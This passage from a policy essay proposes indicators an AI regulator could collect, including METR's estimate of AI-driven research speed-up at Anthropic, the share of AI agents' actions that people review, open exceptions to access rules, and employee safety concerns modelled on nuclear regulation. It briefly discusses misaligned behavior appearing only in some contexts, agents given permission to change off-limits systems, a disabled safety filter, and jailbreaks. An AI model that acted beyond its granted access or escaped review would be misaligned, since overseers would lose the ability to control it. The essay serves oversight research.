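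The summaries go to the Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The law also lets the state share incident reports and reports from employees with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that clause, in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The office's yearly report to the legislature covers only critical safety incidents, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An alarming summary might therefore stay with a few officials in one office.

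The law took effect on January 1, 2026, so a developer on the default schedule should have filed about three summaries by early December. Their contents are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any included a number the state could compare with the previous quarter's.

### What public products don't show

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies also run their models with far more computing power than customers can. Indicators such as jailbreaks and withdrawals don't cover this internal use, even though the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

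A model used inside the company may also be able to do more damage, because it can have permission to change the developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test its successors. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers misaligned behavior that the company knows about or thinks might appear only in certain contexts. It rates such behavior as less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through Anthropic's own.

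Internal use of AI can also speed up AI progress. If models improve at twice the old rate, they change as much in six months as they used to in a year, and a rule that takes a regulator a year to write will be out of date much sooner. Ziosi and colleagues list the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research among the problems that California still has to address. The speed-up from AI is therefore a natural figure to include in the quarterly summaries, and there has been one serious outside attempt to measure it.

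### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

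METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The calculation is simple:

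speed-up = points gained per year now ÷ points gained per year in the baseline period

METR estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean AECI understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that the newer, unreleased models raised it to about 1.9.

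Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

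Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is fair, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous for the same reason that the speed-up is worth tracking. But a regulator could receive the full evidence in confidence while the public got a shorter version.

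Besides making redactions, Anthropic shaped the result by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions, a risk that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face.

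### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an observed or expected doubling of the normal rate of progress, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the normal rate is the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the model was very low, but it asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

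The August report was more informative, but its public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

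The public version's "less than 2" was accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but a regulator who had read only that version would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

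In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

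### Problems with a threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold lies well inside METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so even eleven weeks of privileged access was not enough to determine whether the company had crossed it. The baseline adds to the uncertainty, because two honest analysts could easily disagree by 2 points a year about the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a developer's models now gain 28.5 points a year. If the earlier rate was 14 points a year, the speed-up is 2.04, which is above the threshold, but if it was 16, the speed-up is 1.78, which is below it.

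They could also disagree about what is supposed to have doubled:

| What has become faster or larger | Estimate for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| Progress in algorithms, as Cotra infers it | 2 to 3 times |
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times |
| Research labor, as Cotra infers it | About 10 times |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times |

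Cotra gets from the first row to the fourth in three steps. First, capabilities grow because of better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the growth and only algorithms have accelerated, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Second, research requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra acknowledges that her guess of about 10 is very uncertain, but the steps show why researchers could feel ten times faster while models improve only twice as fast.

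The code figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, compares output per quarter with the average for 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, infers from it that Anthropic's researchers have plausibly more than doubled their speed, though others at METR disagree. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code still needed as much planning and testing as before, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold increase would mean that the other half of the job has become faster too, or that engineers now put less work into each piece of code.

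A rule that required action "when AI doubles the speed of research" would therefore take effect much earlier at a company that surveyed its staff than at one that measured its models. A regulator would have to choose one quantity, one baseline period and one set of benchmarks for all developers. Even then, the benchmarks would need replacing regularly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

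Anthropic's use of expected progress can give a regulator earlier warning, because a forecast can come before an acceleration, while a new trend in a capability index is visible only after several models have come out. But an outsider can't check an expectation, and a company's incentives depend on its audience. Investors may welcome news that AI is speeding up the company's research, while a regulator may respond with an inspection. To address this, developers could file a numerical forecast each quarter, such as a speed-up of 2.2 by next June, along with the measured value for the quarter just ended. By comparing the two, the regulator would know after a year or so which developers' forecasts to trust.

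A speed-up figure this rough can justify only a mild response, like the extra inspection that follows a white result at a reactor. A regulator could send outside assessors once a developer's own estimate reaches 1.5, and wait for their report before deciding on any restrictions.

Assessors' time would limit how often this could happen. METR's work took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it once a year at six developers would occupy three or four people full-time, and repeating it every quarter would take about thirteen, which is more than a new state office is likely to spare for one indicator. Developers would therefore have to produce any quarterly figures, with occasional outside checks.

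### Figures on supervision and access

Other figures about internal use are easier to collect, because they come from a developer's own logs and accounts.

#### Research done by AI

Companies already publish different figures related to the share of research work done by AI. Alphabet has said that AI generates half of Google's new code, while Anthropic reports how much more code its engineers ship. Neither figure measures AI's share of research work, of which coding is only one part.

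Spending might be easier to define. If a developer spends $300 million a year running models for its own research and $700 million on research staff, AI's share is 30%. But this share also depends on prices. If the cost of running the models halved while the amount of AI work and the spending on staff stayed the same, the share would fall to about 18%. The regulator should therefore also ask for a physical quantity, such as the hours that AI agents spent on research tasks.

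#### Agent activity that people review

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers supplement tests of their models with periodic operational metrics that track whether controls remain effective. An obvious one is the share of agents' actions that a person reviews. Suppose agents take a million actions a week and staff review 20,000 of them, or 2%. If the agents' activity triples and staff still review 20,000 actions, the share falls to about 0.7%. A company that reported only the number of reviews would appear to be supervising its agents as well as before.

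This indicator suits a response threshold better than the speed-up does. A regulator could require a developer whose share fell below 1% to hire reviewers, reduce agent activity or explain why neither was necessary. Developers would need a common definition of an action, and would have to report human and automated reviews separately. They would also have to show that their reviewers catch violations, since a hurried reviewer can approve actions without checking them properly. A developer could test this by adding known violations to the review queue and reporting how many were caught.

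#### Exceptions to access rules

Developers sometimes let an agent or a team bypass a rule, for example by giving an agent temporary permission to change a system that is normally off-limits. Each exception may be sensible, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that code reviewers judge changes one at a time, and that published documents name nobody responsible for how access policy drifts overall.

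The age of exceptions matters as much as the number granted:

exceptions open at one time = exceptions granted per day × average days open

A company that grants 20 exceptions a quarter and closes each after 30 days has about 7 open at any time. If it leaves each one open for a year, it has about 80. Either way, it would report 20 new exceptions every quarter, so a regulator should ask for the number still open and the age of the oldest. The threshold could be an expiry date, after which a named manager has to renew the exception or close it.

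Such a rule might have caught the setting that turned off the biological weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms for almost a year. With a 90-day limit, someone would have had to justify the setting within the first three months, if the company had recorded it as an exception.

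## Employee safety concerns, from reactor sites to AI companies

Employees know about problems that logs of AI agents' actions don't record, such as a manager telling an engineer to stop asking about an overdue exception. A regulator could therefore also track how many safety concerns employees raise and what happens afterward. The NRC has collected such reports from nuclear workers for decades. It calls each one an allegation, meaning an unverified claim that something is wrong in an activity it regulates.

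### From a worker's report to the NRC's reply

The NRC encourages workers to take a safety concern to their employer first, but they can go straight to the agency, according to the NRC's *Allegations* leaflet. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), also known as Management Directive 8.8, sets out what happens next:

1. Staff pass the allegation to a coordinator, who logs and tracks it. The NRC acknowledges it to the worker where possible.
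2. A review board decides how to evaluate it. If the danger may be urgent, staff must respond immediately.
3. Inspectors or technical staff examine the claim. A separate Office of Investigations handles suspected deliberate wrongdoing and retaliation.
4. The NRC tells the worker what it concluded. Its goal is to finish within 180 days, according to an older guide, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*.

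The NRC is supposed to share the worker's name only with staff who need it, and the inspectors who check a claim normally don't know who made it. The NRC can disclose the name outside the agency in certain cases, such as to comply with a court order, deal with an urgent danger or investigate wrongdoing. It can also do so when investigating retaliation, because it has to identify the worker to ask the company why it fired them.

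Workers can stay anonymous, but then the NRC can't ask them questions or send them its findings. In 2024 it received an anonymous claim that workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to speak up, and the claim was too vague to evaluate.

The NRC also asks the plant's operator for information whenever it considers that possible and appropriate. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to an earlier version of the directive that told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to operators. The group wanted staff to refer as few as possible. Operators often have the relevant records, but a manager who receives a detailed question may be able to guess who raised the concern.

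### How the NRC reads the counts

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *TVA's Nuclear Allegators* gives a range of 450 to 600 a year between 2012 and 2016. The totals cover reactors, their suppliers, and other users of radioactive material. One allegation can contain several concerns. The NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors over the five years to 2024, and 18% in 2024 alone.

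The national total of allegations is a poor measure of workers' willingness to speak up, partly because it includes concerns submitted by companies, which accounted for 48% of those about deliberate wrongdoing in 2024. When the NRC assesses a site, it therefore counts only allegations from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources. It assumes the anonymous sources are workers.

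In 2024 these onsite counts ranged from zero at several plants to 20 at Saint Lucie in Florida, with a median of three. The NRC looks more closely at any site whose count exceeds a multiple of the median:

| Size of site | Multiple of the median | Count that triggered a review in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 7 or more |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 10 or more |
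| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 14 or more |

The multiples roughly adjust for exposure. Without that adjustment, the NRC would keep investigating construction sites. The project to build two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, produced 38 onsite allegations in 2021, while the finished reactors produced 4 in 2024.

The adjustment makes an unnecessary review much more likely at a one-reactor site with few allegations than at a two-reactor site with the same average. If both sites average three allegations a year and the allegations arrive independently, chance alone would push the one-reactor site to its review threshold of seven about one year in 30, but the two-reactor site to its threshold of ten only about one year in 900.

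Two sites crossed their thresholds in 2024. At Saint Lucie, where the count had risen from 4 to 20, an NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the operations organization. It concluded that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. At Quad Cities, where the count had risen from 3 to 11, inspectors spoke to 179 people and found the environment for raising safety concerns adequate.

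One of the two jumps led to a serious problem and the other didn't. That record justifies sending someone to ask questions, but not imposing a penalty. The NRC considers allegations when it assesses each plant, but they aren't among the ROP's performance indicators, and no number of them gives a plant a white or red rating.

### When workers are afraid to speak

The NRC expects every operator to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. In such a workplace, managers encourage employees to raise concerns, employees feel free to do so without retaliation, and the company reviews each concern promptly, resolves it and tells the employee what it did. The opposite is a chilled work environment, in which a group of employees has become reluctant to report problems.

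When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correcting, it typically sends a chilling effect letter. It sent none in 2024, even though it had substantiated the problem at Saint Lucie. On October 13, 2026, it sent one, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), to Holtec, the owner of a Michigan plant that was preparing to restart. Inspectors had found that most staff felt free to speak, but that supply chain and quality assurance employees were hesitant.

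The inspectors found no violations at Palisades, and the NRC imposed no fine in its letter. It asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter, have an independent organization evaluate the workplace, and submit a plan for the evaluation within 30 days. An AI regulator could use a similar response to require a company to act without first proving that anyone broke a rule.

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that allegations about Palisades rose from 3 in 2024 to 8 in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. An earlier edition shows that only 6 of those 12 had arrived by the end of June. The inspection began on July 20, so the presence of inspectors may have encouraged some of the later reports.

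### Watts Bar in 2016

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, owns Watts Bar, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee. On January 4, 2016, TVA's inspector general received a complaint about a hostile environment among the staff who ran the reactors. The inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC, which issued a chilling effect letter on March 23. NRC (2016) said that some employees might not have felt free to raise concerns, and that people outside the control room might have unduly influenced licensed operators.

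TVA already had its own panel to monitor safety culture. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016), an inspection report from October of that year, records that the panel rated the environment for raising concerns as a strength in November 2015, when the chilled environment was developing. The panel rated the environment acceptable just before the NRC's letter and again two months afterward.

The panel relied partly on surveys in which high percentages of employees said they were willing to raise concerns. NRC inspectors got the same answer when they spoke to 136 employees in September 2016, but they also asked about the consequences. Nearly half thought retaliation was possible. Most doubted that the company would review concerns promptly or resolve them properly.

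Employees also defined a "nuclear safety" concern very narrowly. Many said they would stay silent about problems they considered outside that definition, such as deficient procedures and work orders closed before the work was finished. A survey that asked only about nuclear safety would therefore have missed their reluctance to report problems that could affect it.

The allegation count was a better warning than the panel, though an imprecise one. TVA's inspector general counted 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 31, and the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* lists 30. By any of these counts, Watts Bar had the most of any operating plant, though the Vogtle construction project had 61.

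The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) notes that 18 of the 34 came in the first eight months and 16 in the last four. The monthly rate nearly doubled after TVA began its corrective actions. Conditions may have been getting worse, or the publicity may have made workers more willing to contact the NRC.

The onsite count fell to 11 in 2017, rose to 29 in 2018, and was still 21 in 2019 before dropping to 6 in 2020. A regulator that declared the problem solved after the 2017 drop would have done so too early.

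TVA's management agreed that a chilled environment existed in part of the plant and accepted responsibility for creating it. It also questioned the methods of the inspector general's consultants and argued that they had used outdated information. The NRC found in March 2017 that TVA had given it inaccurate information about the chilled environment. That July, the NRC issued an order under which TVA agreed to extensive corrections. From November 2014 to August 2016, TVA had failed to properly check that firings and other actions against employees complied with the rules protecting them, according to *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order*. A 2009 order had already required such checks.

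*Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) cites the inspector general's finding that 75% of the staff of TVA's employee concerns program, which was supposed to help worried employees, did not feel safe raising concerns themselves. TVA's lawyers had also told staff to write "degraded work environment" instead of "chilled work environment", which would have lowered a count of reported chilled environments.

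### Channels for AI employees

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously within the company. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Companies therefore already have to keep most of the records that a quarterly indicator would need, but the law doesn't require them to tell the state how many reports they receive.

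SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against these employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Contracts can't forbid such reports. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside contractor would not qualify, and a product engineer who noticed that someone had turned off a safety filter might not either. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported a suspected violation of the law, but many worrying practices at an AI company are legal. The NRC, by contrast, takes allegations from anyone, and contractors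 submitted about a fifth of the allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in 2024.

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer questions and receive updates through a secure inbox. A similar inbox would have helped the NRC follow up on the vague complaint from Quad Cities. Since August 2, 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

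US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, as nuclear workers can, and an employment contract couldn't waive these rights. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

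Some companies have published their own policies. OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month to provide an anonymous way to report violations of it, and to ensure that no agreement with employees would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

#### Disputes at OpenAI

These promises followed a dispute over exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and he apologized for the provision. The company dropped it and released former employees from the agreements.

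That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

It is harder to establish why a company dismissed someone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said that a memo he had sent to the board about poor security was part of the reason. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired an executive who opposed its plans for adult content in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited alleged misconduct toward a colleague, which the executive denied, and said the departure was unrelated to any concern the executive had raised. Outsiders can't tell from these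 statements why either person was fired.

### Five possible indicators

A regulator could ask developers to report how many concerns employees raise, the share resolved on time, substantiated cases of retaliation, the use of restrictive exit agreements, and the results of anonymous surveys.

The **number of concerns** employees raise is easy to collect but very hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that little is wrong or that employees are afraid to speak up. Dividing by the number of employees adjusts for company size but not for culture, since one company may formally record complaints that another would handle in conversation.

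Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator would do better to compare each company with its own past than with the median across companies, and to treat a sharp fall in reported concerns as seriously as a sharp rise.

Reporting small numbers can also expose the employees who raised concerns. If a developer has 30 employees who qualify under SB 53 and reports one concern about biological weapons tests, its managers may be able to work out who raised it. The NRC leaves most of its smaller licensees out of its published counts for this reason.

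The **share resolved on time** is well suited to a threshold. For example, a regulator could ask for an explanation if a company resolved fewer than 90% of its concerns within 180 days. But companies can close a concern without fixing the problem. Employees at Watts Bar said the plant's tracking system was good at identifying problems but bad at solving them. Auditors would need to reopen a sample of closed cases and, where possible, ask the people who raised them whether the problem was fixed.

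**Substantiated retaliation** is the most serious of these figures, but it comes late and misses many cases. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns that workers raised in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among the closed cases in which workers had shown a plausible link between their report and their punishment, 83% had ended because the worker withdrew. Settlements also end cases without a finding. Even one confirmed case should prompt an inquiry.

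**Restrictive exit agreements** are much easier to check because the evidence is a written contract. A developer could report how many people left in the quarter and how many signed terms that limited what they could tell a regulator or the public about safety. The threshold could be zero for terms that limit what people can tell a regulator. This indicator wouldn't detect pressure that a manager applied in conversation, but it would have revealed OpenAI's agreements before a journalist did.

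#### Surveys compared with reports

Anonymous surveys can reach employees who would never file a report, but the questions have to cover fear of retaliation as well as willingness to report. In 2016 surveys of departments at the Watts Bar nuclear plant, 67% of engineering workers believed they could report problems without fear of retaliation, compared with 55% in maintenance and 34% in security.

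A company-wide average can hide such differences. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, of whom 60 work on safety. If 95% of the other employees feel free to speak up but only 40% of the safety staff do, the company can truthfully report that 93% of its employees do. The safety staff are the most likely to know about a dangerous model. The regulator should therefore ask for separate results for the teams that test, secure and monitor models, as long as each group is large enough to keep its members anonymous.

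Employees must also believe that the survey is anonymous. At Watts Bar many didn't, because they confused it with other surveys that asked for their work unit, age range, gender and length of service. An outside body should run the survey and ask the same questions at every developer.

The other option is to compare the concerns that reach the regulator with those that stay inside the company:

external share = external reports ÷ (internal reports + external reports)

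A rising share of external reports could mean that employees have lost faith in the internal channel, but the share will also rise if the regulator advertises its hotline. A company with 40 internal reports and 10 external ones has the same 20% share as an equally large company with 4 and 1, where employees may be afraid to use either channel.

The subjects of the reports may be more useful than the ratio. At Saint Lucie, which had a chilled environment, the NRC saw a significant increase in discrimination complaints in 2024, while the plant's own program saw none. At Quad Cities, which didn't have a chilled environment, both the NRC and the plant's program noticed more concerns from the radiation protection department. Two plants are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that frightened employees would take complaints about their managers only to an outsider.

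Surveys are probably better for routine quarterly or yearly tracking, because they produce a figure even when nobody files a report. A mismatch between internal and external reports is a better reason to investigate. In either case, interviews should be the next step. At Saint Lucie, inspectors found the problem only by interviewing the operators. They had first interviewed 12 people from four other departments and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns.

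## Public disclosure or confidential submission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes most of what it measures on its website, including the number of worker allegations at each plant. American reactors also answer to an industry-run organization, which grades every plant but keeps the grades confidential. A regulator that collected figures from AI developers could copy either system or combine parts of both.

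### The NRC's public figures and its security exception

Anyone can look up a reactor on the NRC's website and see its indicators as trend lines, next to the thresholds and any comments from the operator. This is meant to let outsiders judge both the plant and the regulator. The NRC publishes less about its one security indicator, which tracks how often intrusion detectors and cameras around a plant are out of service. It publishes the threshold (white above 0.08), but shows each plant's result only as "green" or "greater than green".

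The NRC explains that its commissioners adopted this policy in November 2004 to avoid helping a possible attacker. By its account, they promised to keep state and local officials informed but withheld inspection findings and the schedules of planned security inspections. EHS Today's *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* describes how they later relaxed the policy slightly, with a directive to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports, which indicate whether inspectors found anything.

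The public also gets national totals through a report that the NRC must send to Congress. In 2025, the NRC carried out 156 security inspections at nuclear power plants, which led to 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated enforcement actions.

Nobody outside the government can tell whether this secrecy has ever stopped an attack. The public labels reveal very little, because the security indicator stayed green at every reactor from 2015 to 2024. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the NRC to test security properly. In April 2026 the agency decided to phase out the inspections in which it stages a mock attack at each plant every three years, and the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the change as weakening security. The published figures aren't detailed enough to show whether it will.

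### INPO's private grades

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They reasoned that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each site. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown.

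INPO tells the plant's chief executive the grade privately, along with comments that may not appear in the written report and that INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) calls "often more intuitive". Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1.

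The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, reads INPO's reports at INPO's office and charges less to insure sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its coverage.

A plant's competitors and its insurer see its grades, so the grades are secret mainly from the public. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year, notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, and encourages operators to let NRC staff read evaluations on site. In 2007, INPO ran the database from which the NRC drew operating data for its oversight.

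#### Evidence that the grades work

In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic scrams a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91% and most plants had no automatic scrams. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT modeling study that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. But NRC regulation changed over the same years, and operators had their own reasons to improve, since recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. Every utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

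Individual cases show more clearly how private pressure works. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It had less success at first with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive problems there, including employees asleep on the job. More letters and meetings followed, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. INPO's private criticism had real force only after that public order, when it attacked the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

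INPO's grades seem to separate plants better than the NRC's indicators now do. When the oil spill commission reviewed them, seven to ten of the 66 sites (10% to 15%) had a grade of 3 or 4. INPO raises its standards as the industry improves, whereas the NRC has mostly kept its thresholds the same while nearly every figure turned green. Reviewers may also find it easier to give a colleague a bad grade in private. The comparison isn't exact, though, because INPO grades plants against excellence and the NRC only assesses whether they are safe enough.

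### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue first that outsiders catch things a regulator misses. Beyond Nuclear could rank every reactor over 23 years because the NRC publishes each reactor's place in the Action Matrix. Anyone can find the faulty standard deviation behind the threshold for emergency drills because the NRC published its method. A state AI office with a few staff would benefit even more from free checking by universities and rival companies.

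Publishing an indicator also puts pressure on a developer that lags behind its peers, even if the regulator does nothing. Customers can switch to another developer, investors can ask questions, and engineers can decide where to work. INPO also relies on embarrassment, but only in front of a few dozen executives.

The risk of capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees, is probably the strongest argument for public disclosure. If only the regulator sees a bad figure, it can ignore it without the public knowing. AI expertise is also scarce, so people move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Among the contributors to the report by Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement California's law, one has since joined the state office that receives developers' reports, one has joined Anthropic and one has joined OpenAI. There is nothing improper in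 these moves, but they are a reason to publish the figures.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, for example, has defended plans for fewer NRC inspections partly by citing the nuclear industry's robust safety culture. He also told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's grades are the best evidence of whether the industry's safety culture is robust, but the public can't see them.

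Private oversight also depends on companies wanting to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's program for reactor suppliers in April 2026. An AI developer could also stay out of a safety program run by its rivals if it thought little of it. The oil spill commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. It cited a voluntary program, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

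### The case for confidentiality

Those who favor confidential reporting say that people describe their mistakes more honestly when what they say won't be used against them. The best evidence comes from the safety reports that pilots send to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration had set up its own program in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent it more than two million reports.

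That is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of confidentiality, since pilots who report promptly can also escape a penalty. NASA also warns that its totals can't be used to measure how often events happen, because reporting is voluntary. The aviation example is therefore a good reason to protect an engineer's account of what went wrong, but a much weaker reason to hide a quarterly count that the law requires a company to file.

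**Trade secrets** are a more serious obstacle for AI developers than they were for INPO's founders, most of whom sold electricity in separate territories. In an interview by Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, the INPO executive explains that new reactor companies compete on their designs, and that some will not talk to INPO without a nondisclosure agreement. AI developers are in the same position. They might also worry about antitrust law if their chief executives met privately to compare results, a concern the oil spill commission raised about the oil industry. However, trade secrecy is a much better reason to withhold methods than outcomes. Anthropic understandably redacted evidence in METR's assessment that could help rivals speed up, but the estimate of Anthropic's own speed-up was still published.

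The NRC withholds security results because publishing them could help attackers, and this reason applies directly to AI developers. A published list of unpatched systems or working jailbreaks would show attackers how to break in.

Companies also worry about **being punished for honesty**. If every near miss made the news, lawyers would advise companies to classify as few events as possible as near misses. Confidentiality solves only part of this problem, because the regulator could still open an investigation after reading a report, so companies would still want a safe harbor.

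### What each AI indicator would give away

These objections apply to some indicators much more than others:

| Indicator | What publication could reveal | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model withdrawals | Very little, since users notice | Each one, with the reason, at once |
| Safeguard failures | A live weakness, if the report describes the technique | Counts by severity every quarter, and techniques after the fix |
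| Serious incidents | The victim's identity or an open vulnerability | A short account once the victim has closed the hole |
| Security | Where the company's defenses are thin | A color, with the figures going only to the regulator |
| Internal AI use | Methods that would help rivals speed up | The estimated speed-up and the share of agent activity that people review |
| Employee concerns | Who complained | Yearly totals for the whole company |

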